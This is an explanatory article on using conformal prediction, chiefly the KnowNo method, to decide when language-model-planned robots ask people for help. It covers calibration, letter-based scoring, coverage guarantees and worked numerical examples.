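# Conformal prediction for deciding when language-model-planned robots ask for help

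## Why a robot needs a rule for asking, and what conformal prediction offers

Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that turns the scores of any predictive model into sets of answers that contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. Since 2023, roboticists have applied it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language and plan with a large language model. Such a robot has to decide for each task whether to act on the instruction or ask the person what they meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this use of conformal prediction under the name KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know".

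Their recurring example is set in an office kitchen. A person tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, and the instruction could mean either. If the robot picks the metal bowl, it may ruin the microwave or start a fire, whereas it takes the person a few seconds to answer a question about which bowl to use.

The robot can go wrong because the instruction is ambiguous or because the model makes an error. With an ambiguous instruction, even a planner that understood English perfectly would still have two bowls to choose from. If the metal bowl were removed, the instruction would have only one reading, but a language model might still give a high score to a wrong action, such as one involving an object that is not in the scene. The two causes overlap in practice. A planner that knows metal does not belong in a microwave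 can rule out one bowl without asking, so some apparent ambiguity in the words is really a gap in the planner's knowledge. No such fact helps with "put the yellow block next to the green bowl", another of the test instructions, when the person has a particular side in mind. The robot cannot observe either cause directly. It has only a few candidate actions and a score for each, and either cause can produce a low or divided score.

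### How a language-model planner works

A language-model planner is a language model that turns an instruction and a text description of the scene into the robot's next action. In KnowNo, the language model handles only text. An object detector lists what is on the counter, and software puts that list in a prompt with the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model then writes possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". Once the robot has chosen one, a low-level controller converts it into movement. For simple table-top tasks, the controller computes a pick-and-place motion from the objects' positions, but for most of the kitchen tasks it is a separately trained policy that works from camera images.

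SayCan, an influential early planner, had no step at which the robot could ask for help. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a mobile robot a library of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At every step, the language model scored how well each description would continue the plan, and a learned value function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product of the two scores, added its description to the prompt, and repeated the process until the top choice was "done". If two drinks had nearly equal scores, the robot fetched the higher-scoring one without asking.

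Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged that the robot chose the right actions (plan success) for 84% of the instructions and also carried them out correctly (task success) for 74%. In a real office kitchen, plan success was 81% and task success was 60%. A rule for when to ask for help affects plan success directly, and affects task success only by changing the plan. Ahn and colleagues list ambiguous references, such as a request for a drink with caffeine, among the system's weak points.

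*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that could ask a person questions. As the robot worked, the system added text feedback to the prompt, such as whether the last skill had succeeded or which objects were in view. In one kitchen case study, the model also ended each planning step with either "and continue" or "and ask". After "and ask" it wrote a free-form question, and the person's free-form reply could confirm a fact about the scene or change the plan. The system relied on prompting alone to decide when to ask, so an engineer who wants the robot to ask more or less often has to rewrite the prompt and test the result. Ren and colleagues object that keeping such a robot from relying too much on the person takes careful prompting.

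Neither design lets a user set the success rate. Raters measured SayCan's 84% afterwards, and a user who needed 95% had no way to request it. Having the robot ask whenever the model scores its best action below, say, 85% would solve this only if actions with a score of 85% turned out right 85% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn against taking such scores at face value, since they may be badly overfit or otherwise untrustworthy. Having the model state its confidence is not a safe substitute either. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, examined four models working as agents over as many as 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Those were not robot trials, but a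 prompted planner uses the same kind of signal when it labels itself certain or uncertain.

### A chosen success rate, with few questions

Ren and colleagues set two aims for KnowNo, which they together call "uncertainty alignment". The robot should ask for help often enough to complete tasks at a target success rate the user picks, and it should ask as little as possible while doing so. The target success rate is written 1 − ε, so ε = 0.15 means a target of 85%.

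If the person always answers truthfully, a robot can meet the first aim, at any target for plan success, by asking before every action. But then the person is doing the planning. A version that never asked and always took the highest-scored option chose correctly in 62% of the kitchen trials. A useful rule would have the robot ask mainly on tasks where its highest-scored option is likely to be wrong.

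In Ren and colleagues' formal statement, "as little as possible" means minimising the average number of options the robot keeps. This is not the same as minimising interruptions, because a choice between five actions and a choice between two both interrupt the person once. Cutting the list from five to two only makes the question easier. A user would probably care more about the help rate, the share of tasks or steps on which the robot asks. Ren and colleagues leave minimising it directly to future work.

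The target applies to a population of tasks. Each task counts as a random draw of a scene, an instruction and the goal the person has in mind, and a target of 85% means that over many such draws the robot should get at least 85 in 100 right. The target doesn't give a separate figure for any single task, such as the one with the two bowls on the counter this morning.

### The rank argument

The first book on conformal prediction, by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, was published in 2005. KnowNo uses a variant called split conformal prediction, which uses separate data to fit the model and to calibrate it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces this variant to a 2002 paper. The separation suits a robot that runs on a ready-made language model, because the model is already fitted and every labelled task can be used for calibration.

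Those labelled tasks form the calibration set, which typically contains a few hundred past tasks for which someone has recorded the correct action. For each task, the language model scores a short list of candidate actions, and the procedure keeps one number, the nonconformity score, which is one minus the model's score for the correct action. A high nonconformity score therefore means that the model rated the correct action poorly. Together, these nonconformity scores measure how badly this model tends to underrate correct actions on this kind of task.

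Now the robot hears the instruction about the bowl. The correct action for this task has a nonconformity score as well, but the robot cannot look it up, because it does not know which action is correct. It is still possible to work out where that score is likely to fall. Suppose, to keep the counting easy, that the calibration set holds only 19 tasks. Put their scores in order from lowest to highest and slot in the new one. It can land in any of 20 positions: below all the others, in one of the 18 gaps between neighbours, or above them all. If the new task is statistically like the old ones, each position is equally likely. In 17 cases out of 20, then, which is 85%, the new score is no higher than the seventeenth of the old ones. (Ties need some extra care, which does not change the result.)

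The robot uses the seventeenth score as a cutoff and keeps each candidate action that would score at or below it if that action were the correct one. In terms of the model's own scores, the cutoff becomes a threshold, the lowest score at which a candidate is kept. The kept candidates form the prediction set. The correct action passes this test with a probability of 85%, so the prediction set contains it with the same probability. The share of tasks whose prediction set contains the correct action is called coverage. For other targets and larger calibration sets, a short formula gives the position of the cutoff, but the reasoning is the same.

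If exactly one action remains in the prediction set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. The robot can also use the set to decide what to ask, which it could not do with only a label of "uncertain". If both bowls are in the set, it asks which bowl. As long as the person answers truthfully, the robot makes the right choice whenever the set contains the correct action, so a guarantee about how often that happens also applies to how often plans succeed.

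This argument depends on the 20 positions being equally likely, which rests on an assumption called exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain it informally as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. For a robot, this means that the order of the tasks carries no information, so the new task could just as well have been in the calibration set. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the more familiar one of independent draws from a single distribution. Suppose 50 kitchen tasks are written on cards and someone draws 20 without putting any back. Each draw changes what is left, so the draws are not independent, but every order is equally likely and the rank argument still holds.

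The argument fails if later tasks differ from the calibration tasks. This can happen when an engineer collects the calibration tasks in an office kitchen and then sends the robot to a workshop, or when a household swaps its plastic bowls for metal ones halfway through the year. The new score may then fall near the top of the order far more often than one time in 20. Successive steps of a single plan are also a problem, because the robot's action at one step changes the scene at the next.

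The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume that the language model is any good. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with an extreme case. If the scores are pure noise, the prediction set is a random sample of the possible answers, just large enough to contain the right one at the chosen rate, so it is useless even though its coverage is valid. For a robot with five candidate actions and a target coverage of 85%, each candidate would stay in the set with a probability of about 85%, leaving a little over four on average. The robot would hardly ever have only one option left, so it would ask for help nearly every time.

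Ren and colleagues ran into a milder form of this when they replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks, without the physical robot. GPT-3.5 favoured options labelled D and E over those labelled A and B, which made its scores a worse guide to the correct action. With the target at 85%, plan success was 87% with either model, but switching to GPT-3.5 increased the average prediction set from 2.22 options to 2.50 and the help rate from 67% to 86%.

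KnowNo's coverage holds whatever the model's scores are like, but its aim of asking for little help depends on those scores. For that aim, Ren and colleagues rely on an older theorem that the prediction sets are on average the smallest any method with the same coverage can produce, provided that the model's scores are the true probabilities of each action being correct. They suggest that this may be a good approximation for language models trained on large amounts of text. It was evidently a poor one for GPT-3.5, whose scores depended partly on which letter stood in front of an action.

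## Turning an instruction into a short list of scored actions

The actions have letters in front of them because KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice test. The language model writes the options in one query and chooses among them in a second. Ren and colleagues print both prompts for a task in the office kitchen. A Coke, a bottled unsweetened tea and a Pepsi are on the counter, and the person says, "Put the Coke in the drawer please." The kitchen has more than one drawer, so it is unclear which one the person means.

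### From the instruction to five letters

The first prompt is few-shot, meaning it includes worked examples. It begins with the fixed parts of the scene, which are a counter with closed top and middle drawers, and bins for landfill, recycling and compost. Four examples from other scenes follow, each with the objects on the counter, an instruction, and four possible next steps lettered A to D. The prompt ends with the Coke scene, and the model continues the pattern by writing four options for it.

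The examples show the model that the options should differ in meaning, not just in wording. They don't mark any option as correct, and some are plainly wrong. In one example, the person asks for a bag of chips, and the options include kettle chips even though the counter has only jalapeño and rice chips.

For the Coke, the model's four options are: pick up the Coke, pick it up and put it in the top drawer, pick it up and put it in the bottom drawer, and pick up the Pepsi. Software then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and letters them A to E. In the printed example, the top drawer is B, the bottom drawer is C and the added option is D.

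The second prompt, which has no worked examples, repeats the scene and the instruction, shows the lettered list, and asks the model for the correct option as a single letter. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). KnowNo uses the probabilities of the five letters at this point as the scores of the five options, rather than just taking the letter the model would write. If B scored 0.48 and C scored 0.41, for example, the near tie would reflect the missing information about the drawer.

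Ren and colleagues give two reasons for the multiple-choice format. It turns choosing a plan into predicting one token, which language models are trained to do, and the training data already include multiple-choice tests.

### Letter scores against sentence scores

A more obvious method would score each action by the probability that the model would write it out in full. For a sentence y made of the tokens σ₁ to σₖ, that probability is a product:

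p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁)

No factor is greater than one, so each additional word can only lower the product. Suppose every word is one token with a probability of 0.8. "Pick up the coke" has four words and scores about 0.41, while "pick up the coke and put it in the top drawer" has eleven and scores about 0.09. The shorter action scores nearly five times as high, even though it leaves the can in the robot's gripper.

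Paraphrases also make the scores misleading, because the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same action, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it". One wording may score low only because there are many other ways to say it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which partly inspired KnowNo, deals with this by sampling many outputs and grouping them by meaning. KnowNo avoids the sampling by asking the model for options that already differ in meaning, so it depends on the model to write a varied list.

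Ren and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on tasks where a simulated robot arm moves blocks and bowls around a table. In the attribute setting, the instruction uses an unusual word for an object or colour, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. In the spatial setting it doesn't say which side ("next to"), and in the numeric setting it gives a vague number ("a few blocks"). The model wrote the options the same way throughout, and only the scoring changed. The two sentence scores were the raw product above and perplexity, which corrects for length by averaging the log probability over the tokens. With the target success rate at 85%, the help rates were as follows.

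| Ambiguity | Variance in option length | Letter scores | Raw sentence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Spatial | 2.81 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Because all three scores went through conformal calibration, a worse score makes the robot ask more questions. In the numeric setting, letter scores left an average of 2.17 of the five options in the prediction set, while both sentence scores left 4.06. Random scores would have left only slightly more than 4.06, so the sentence scores were almost useless in this setting.

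The gap is widest where the options differ most in length. For instance, "Put a handful of receptacles at the right side of the blue block" produced some options that name two objects and others that name three. But there are only three settings, and they also differ in how ambiguous they are. If length were the whole problem, perplexity should have done better than the raw product, but it didn't. Ren and colleagues suggest that asking a multiple-choice question itself makes the model's confidence more accurate. That seems plausible, because the second prompt shows the model all the options at once, whereas the prompt for sentence scores doesn't include the list.

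### What "an option not listed here" does

The model writes only four candidates, and the right action may not be one of them. The Coke example itself shows how this can happen. The scene description mentions a top drawer and a middle drawer, but the model's options offer the top and the bottom. Read literally, none of the four would suit a person who wanted the middle drawer. (Ren and colleagues elsewhere call the second drawer the bottom one, so a human labeller might have let it pass.)

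With only four options, a task whose right action the model left out would have no correct letter, and no threshold could bring that action into the prediction set. If this happened on 20% of tasks, coverage could never exceed 80%. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", removes this limit. When all four candidates are wrong, the person who labels the calibration set marks the fifth option as correct, so every task has a correct letter with a score that the procedure can use.

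When the robot is in use and the prediction set includes the option "none of the listed actions", the person can choose it and supply the right action. If the set contains only that option, the robot has no action to carry out and must ask for help. A planner that writes poor lists can therefore still reach its target success rate, but some of the successful plans will come from the person.

The extra option, "an option not listed here", can also take probability away from good candidates. Ren and colleagues give several kitchen examples comparing KnowNo with a simpler rule that uses the same scores. The simpler rule adds options from the highest score down until their total passes a set level. For the instruction "Bring me a fruit", with an apple and an orange on the counter, it kept the apple and the extra option, so the model had scored the extra option above the orange, which was also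 a good answer. For "Bring me something to drink", the extra option scored higher than two of the three acceptable drinks.

### Preferences for letters and for drawers

GPT-3.5's bias towards the letters D and E shows why KnowNo shuffles the options. If the software always put the added "not listed" option last, that option would always be labelled E, and GPT-3.5 would favour it on every task. Shuffling spreads the bias over different actions from task to task but doesn't remove it. The correct action is still labelled A or B in about two tasks out of five, and its score is then too low. Calibration has to set the threshold low enough to allow for those tasks, which lets more wrong actions into the prediction sets for the other tasks.

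Shuffling does not affect the model's preference for a particular action. In another printed task, the person says "Put the soda in the drawer" when there are a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below it. The model listed all four combinations, and KnowNo kept only one, the Coke in the top drawer. This happened to be what the person meant, so the task counted as a success even though the robot asked no question. Ren and colleagues present it as a sign of the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

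The format also needs a model that answers multiple-choice questions well. Ren and colleagues tried the *davinci* version of GPT-3, then the strongest model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and its accuracy on their questions was very low. When they fine-tuned it on thousands of examples, it only overfit.

### Which models still expose token probabilities

KnowNo can use a model only if the probabilities of all five letters are available. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read them, because the model computes them at every step. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company decides which probabilities, if any, to return.

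OpenAI offers these numbers, as logarithms known as "logprobs", for only some of its current models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only when the model's reasoning effort is set to "none", so that it answers without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI recommends for more complex work, do not. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also states that GPT-6 Astra does not support log probabilities. Its November entry for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't mention log probabilities.

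Even a model that returns log probabilities may not return enough of them. KnowNo needs scores for all five answer letters, including the four that the model did not choose. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer tested four earlier models, and all four returned the probability of the chosen token. When the developer asked for two or more candidates per position, GPT-5.1 returned up to five, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error. Another developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini still failed. These tests were informal, and the errors look more like bugs than deliberate limits, but an engineer would have to run the same check before building a robot on such a model.

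### When the model reasons before it answers

Reasoning also changes what a letter's probability means. Suppose the model writes a passage of reasoning, r, before it gives its letter. The probability that it will end up answering B is then an average over all the passages that it might have written:

P(B) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(B | r)

A single run gives P(B | r) for only one passage. If that passage ends with the claim that cans usually go in the top drawer, the model will give B a probability close to one, even if half of its other runs would have ended with the bottom drawer. The letter scores from any one run therefore don't measure the uncertainty about the drawer, which appears as disagreement between runs.

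Reasoning before scoring can hide the model's uncertainty if it settles on one option, because the letter is then decided before the options are scored. Reasoning that concludes "either drawer would fit" leaves the scores divided. Introspective planning, a later variant in which the model reasons from retrieved examples before scoring, aims to keep the scores divided when the instruction is ambiguous. Coverage holds in either case, provided that the model reasons in the same way on the calibration tasks. But if nearly all the scores are close to zero or one, and some of the confident ones are wrong, the threshold has to be very low and the prediction sets grow.

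### Scores from repeated sampling

One can estimate the average over passages by running the same query many times and counting the answers. This doesn't require access to token probabilities, so it works with any model that returns text.

Ren and colleagues tested a version of this against KnowNo. They queried the model 20 times per task, each time with a different random selection of worked examples in the prompt, and scored each letter by its share of the answers. At lower target success rates, this method achieved high success with little help. But on some tasks none of the 20 answers was the correct option, so that option scored zero. Beyond a certain level of help, success stopped improving. The method also took 20 times as much computation as a single query.

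Zeros are hard to avoid when scores come from counts. An option that the model would choose 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 independent queries, and a 60% chance in ten. If it never appears, it scores zero, the same as an absurd option, whereas token probabilities would give it 0.05 and rank it higher.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines repeated sampling with conformal prediction. The system translates a robot's instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "pick up bottle 3 but never enter living room 1". It builds each formula one piece at a time, with no list of options to choose from. At every step, it sends the same prompt to GPT-4o ten times, discards answers that break the format rules, and scores each remaining answer by its frequency.

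Without a fixed list, paraphrases become a problem again, so the system merges answers that are close in meaning. In an example with five queries, two answers refer to picking up a red box, one to a red package and one to a green bottle, and the fifth is invalid. Before merging, the box scores 0.5 and the package and bottle score 0.25 each. A numerical measure of similarity rates "red box" and "red package" as near-synonyms, so the system counts them together and the box's score rises to 0.75. Sundarsingh and colleagues warn that a merging threshold set too low will combine answers that mean different things. The robot with two bowls on the counter, for example, could treat "metal bowl" and "plastic bowl" as the same answer and miss the difference it should ask about.

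The correct answer may not appear in the sample. During calibration, a person types in the missing answer, and it gets a score of zero, the worst possible. When the system is in use, the missing answer cannot enter the prediction set, so the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure. KnowNo would instead let the person supply the missing action and carry on.

A few zeros during calibration do no harm, but too many make the prediction sets useless. With 200 calibration instructions, the number used in the main experiments, a 95% target puts the cutoff at the 191st-lowest nonconformity score. Ten instructions with a typed-in answer are then enough to lower the threshold to zero, so the prediction set formally contains every output the model could produce. At a 99% target, two such instructions are enough.

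More queries per step make such zeros rarer and rank the answers more finely, but each query costs money. With fewer queries, the system may ask for help more often. Sundarsingh and colleagues show that the guarantee holds for any number of queries, as long as the number is the same during calibration and in use. An engineer who calibrates with ten queries per step and later cuts them to five has changed the distribution of the scores and would have to calibrate again.

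## Setting the threshold and deciding whether to ask

KnowNo computes the threshold once, before the robot starts work. On each new task, the robot counts how many of the five letter scores reach it.

### The calibration procedure

For tasks with a single planning step, Ren and colleagues calibrate as follows.

1. Collect N tasks of the kind the robot will face. For each one, the model writes its options and a person marks the correct one.
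2. The model scores the options. Record one minus the score of the correct option, which is the task's nonconformity score.
3. Sort the N nonconformity scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. Call it q̂.
4. On a new task, keep every option that scores at least 1 − q̂.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up to a whole number", and the threshold is 1 − q̂. N + 1 is the number of old tasks plus the new one, so 19 old tasks and a target of 85% give 20 × 0.85 = 17, as in the rank argument.

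Angelopoulos and Bates show that coverage, averaged over calibration sets, is at least 1 − ε and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1). With 400 calibration tasks, the upper bound is about a quarter of a percentage point above 1 − ε. If ε is smaller than 1/(N + 1), the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, so q̂ is infinite and the robot keeps every option on every task.

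### Where the 400 tasks came from

For each test setting, Ren and colleagues defined the possible scenes, instructions and goals, and a program drew 400 tasks from them at random. Each kitchen scene had three objects from a list of 18, and the instruction came from one of seven equally likely types. Some instructions have one plain meaning, such as "Bring me a Coke". Others require the model to infer the object, such as "I want a healthy fruit to munch on", which means the apple. Either a Red Bull or the jalapeño chips would satisfy a request for something with a kick. Other instructions leave out which drawer the person means, refer to an object only as "it", or could lead to something unsafe. GPT-4 wrote the more inventive instructions.

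The program also picks the goal at random. For "Put the Coke in the drawer", it picks one of the two drawers with equal probability. The planner is not given this choice, but the labeller needs it to mark one option as correct. Suppose the model always gives the top drawer 0.55 and the other drawer 0.35. Half of these tasks then enter the calibration set with a nonconformity score of 0.45 and half with 0.65. Such tasks raise q̂ and lower the threshold, so ambiguous instructions affect the threshold even though nobody labels them as ambiguous.

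Labelling 400 one-step tasks took about an hour and a half, or 13.5 seconds each, but this speed depends on having a program that can generate realistic tasks. For a home robot, Ren and colleagues envisage a collection phase in which the user gives instructions and also states what they meant. At ten instructions a day, collecting 400 tasks would take 40 days.

To raise the target from 85% to 90%, an engineer only has to read a different position from the same sorted list. Replacing the model that scores the options means running all 400 tasks through the new model, but the labels remain usable. Changing the prompt for writing the options produces new lists, which someone has to label again. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) also calibrates on 400 tasks and needs another 400 labelled tasks for its library of examples.

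### Nine tasks worked by hand

A calibration set of nine tasks is far too small for real use, but small enough to work through on paper. Suppose the model gave the correct actions these scores:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

The nonconformity scores, from lowest to highest, are then:

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

For a target of 80%, ε = 0.2. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, the eighth score is 0.70, and the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Suppose a person asks the robot to put the Coke in the drawer. The model assigns 0.55 to the top drawer, 0.35 to the middle drawer, and the remaining 0.10 across the other three options. Only the two drawers meet the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means.

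With a target of 70%, the position is 7, q̂ is 0.55 and the threshold rises to 0.45. Only the top drawer passes, so the robot puts the Coke there without asking. The table adds three other targets, assuming the last three options score 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02.

| Target | Position | q̂ | Threshold | Options kept | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5th | 0.30 | 0.70 | none | asks |
| 70% | 7th | 0.55 | 0.45 | top drawer | acts |
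| 80% | 8th | 0.70 | 0.30 | top and middle drawer | asks |
| 90% | 9th | 0.90 | 0.10 | top and middle drawer | asks |
| 95% | 10th | infinite | none | all five | asks |

At 95%, the formula selects the tenth-ranked score, but there are only nine, so the robot keeps every option. At 50%, the robot goes back to asking even though the user demands less of it, because the threshold is so high that neither drawer passes, and an empty set also makes the robot ask. Since the five scores add up to one, the highest is at least 0.2, so the set can be empty only when the threshold is above 0.2. If the threshold is above 0.5, at most one option can pass, so the robot asks only when the set is empty and it has no choices to offer.

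In the 70% row, the robot will pick the wrong drawer on 45% of tasks like this one if the model's 0.55 is accurate. A 70% target allows this as long as the robot succeeds often enough on easier tasks to keep its average success rate at or above 70%.

### From coverage to plan success

The coverage guarantee also applies to plan success if each task has exactly one correct option and the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues make the second assumption, which a later section drops. Under these conditions, the plan succeeds whenever the set contains the correct option, because the robot either carries out that option if it is the only one in the set or asks the person, who picks it.

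- The set holds one listed action. This must be the correct one, and the robot carries it out without asking.
- The set holds several options, or only "an option not listed here". The robot asks, and the person picks the correct option or supplies the missing action.

A set that contains the correct option cannot be empty. The probability of a correct plan is therefore at least the coverage, which is at least 1 − ε.

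In the remaining tasks, the set misses the correct option. If the set holds one wrong action, the robot carries it out without asking. If it holds several, the person sees that none is right and, in Ren and colleagues' setup, halts the robot. An empty set also leaves the person nothing to choose. All of these count as failures under the guarantee, although only in the first case could the robot do something harmful, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. If the person named the right action instead of halting the robot, some of the other tasks would succeed, so plan success can be higher than coverage.

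### A guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn

The coverage level 1 − ε is an average over two random draws, the new task and the calibration set. But an engineer collects one calibration set, computes one threshold and leaves the robot to use it for months. The coverage for that particular threshold can differ from 1 − ε. If the calibration tasks happened to be easy, the threshold is too high, and the robot misses the correct option too often for as long as it uses that threshold.

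With nine tasks and ε = 0.2, coverage averages 80%, but about 44% of all possible nine-task sets would give coverage below 80%, and 7% would give less than 60%.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) raised this problem a year before KnowNo, which two of them later worked on. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, they objected that an existing conformal method for predicting robot failures did not generally give guarantees that hold with high probability over the data collected. Vovk (2012) had already provided a remedy for split conformal prediction in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, by working out how likely a given calibration set is to fall short of the target coverage, and by how much. According to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), no comparable result for a finite amount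 of data was then known for other distribution-free methods.

When scores do not tie, the coverage obtained from a randomly drawn calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

coverage ~ Beta(N + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean "round down". The symbol ε̂ stands for the working error rate, which is the number that actually goes into the quantile formula. It may be smaller than the ε that the user chose. Ren and colleagues pick ε̂ so that coverage reaches 1 − ε for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets:

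Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v) ≥ 1 − ε

Here Beta⁻¹(δ; …) is the value that the coverage falls below with probability δ. They use δ = 0.01, so an engineer who follows the procedure has a 99% chance of drawing a calibration set that gives at least the target coverage. Liang and colleagues use the same rule and δ.

With N = 400, a target of 85% and no correction, ε̂ is 0.15, v is 60 and q̂ is the 341st-lowest score. Average coverage is 85.0%, but about 48% of calibration sets give less than 85%, and 1% give less than 80.6%.

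Counting gives the corrected position. Coverage misses the target only if q̂ falls below the 85th percentile of nonconformity scores, the score that 85% of all possible tasks stay below. On average, 60 of 400 calibration tasks score above this percentile, but the number varies by chance. If q̂ is the 357th-lowest score, it can fall below the percentile only when 43 or fewer tasks score above it, which happens in about 0.8% of calibration sets and is within the allowed 1%. If q̂ is the 356th-lowest score, a miss can also happen with 44 tasks above the percentile, which raises the probability to about 1.3%, over the limit.

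q̂ moves from the 341st score to the 357th, v drops to 44, and the working ε̂ is about 44/401 = 0.11. A user who asks for 85% coverage therefore gets 357/401, or 89.0%, on average. The extra four points come from a lower threshold, which means larger prediction sets and usually more questions.

Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which needs only a square root:

ε̂ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

For the same 400 tasks, it subtracts 0.076 from ε, leaving a working ε̂ of 0.074 and average coverage of about 93%. This is also safe but more cautious than necessary, so the exact Beta value is worth computing.

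Exchangeable tasks are enough for the average guarantee, but Vovk's stronger guarantee requires the tasks to be independent draws from one distribution. Even then, there is a remaining 1% chance that the guarantee fails. If the 400 tasks were unusually easy, it would be impossible to tell from their scores alone, and finding out would require more labelled tasks.

### How many labelled tasks are enough

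More calibration tasks bring the typical coverage closer to the target. The table applies the Beta formula to three calibration set sizes, with a target of 85% and δ = 0.01. The labelling times assume 13.5 seconds per task.

| Tasks | Labelling time | Position without correction | Position with correction | Average coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 minutes | 86th | 94th | 93.1% |
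| 400 | 1.5 hours | 341st | 357th | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.75 hours | 851st | 877th | 87.6% |

Going from 100 calibration tasks to 400 takes about an hour and reduces excess coverage by four points. Adding another 600 takes more than two hours and reduces it by only a point and a half. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 is roughly enough for most purposes. With 1,000 tasks and a target of 90%, coverage usually lies between 88% and 92% without any correction. If a program can generate the robot's tasks, 400 looks like a reasonable compromise, but that is a lot to label if each label requires a conversation with a user.

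Higher targets need more calibration data. The highest finite threshold available is the largest calibration score, and even that may be too low to guarantee the target. With δ = 0.01, a finite q̂ exists only if there are at least 29 calibration tasks for a target of 85%, 90 for 95%, and 459 for 99%. A set of 400 is therefore too small for a 99% target at this confidence level, unless the robot keeps every option and asks every time.

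### Smallest sets and fewest questions

Ren and colleagues cite a theorem on small prediction sets from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016). Among all rules that reach a given coverage, the one with the smallest average set keeps every option whose true probability of being correct is above a threshold that is the same for every task.

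The reasoning resembles packing a bag. Keeping an option always adds one item to the list, and it adds the option's own probability to the coverage. The cheapest way to reach the required coverage is to take the most probable options first, across all tasks, and stop when there is enough. Stopping at a certain point is the same as setting a threshold. (A technical condition rules out large ties exactly at the threshold.)

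KnowNo uses the same kind of rule with the model's letter scores, so the theorem applies only if these scores equal the true probabilities. Even then, if the correction for the calibration set raises coverage from the 85% target to 89%, the sets are the smallest possible for 89% coverage, but 85% coverage would allow smaller ones.

Shorter sets need not mean fewer interruptions, so the theorem doesn't support Liang and colleagues' suggestion that robots using conformal prediction need the least human intervention for a desired success rate. On the kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with a version that Google had further trained to follow instructions. The average set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the help rate was 67% with both models. The second model had mostly reduced sets of three or four options to smaller ones that still required a question.

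Even with perfect scores, the smallest prediction sets can make a robot ask for help more often than necessary. For example, half of a robot's tasks might involve choosing between two drawers, with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 of being the right choice. The other half might involve four snacks, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The user wants the robot to succeed on at least 80% of tasks.

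A threshold of 0.3 keeps both drawers and two of the snacks. Coverage is 100% on the drawer tasks and 60% on the snack tasks, which averages 80%. Each set has two options, and no rule can reach 80% coverage with a smaller average set size. But the robot asks for help on every task.

Under another rule, the robot acts on its top option if that option scores at least 0.7, and otherwise shows the person the whole list. It puts things in the more likely drawer without asking and is right 70% of the time. For snacks, it lists all four options and the person always finds the right one. Plan success rises to 85% and the help rate falls from 100% to 50%, but the average set grows to 2.5 options, so this rule is worse by the theorem's measure.

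The second rule is classification with a reject option, an older idea in which a classifier may decline to answer. Sadinle and colleagues point out that declining amounts to returning the full list of labels. Once the robot decides to interrupt, each extra option raises the chance of success without causing another interruption, but gives the person more to read. A user with busy hands might prefer fewer, longer questions, while someone choosing from a spoken list might prefer shorter ones.

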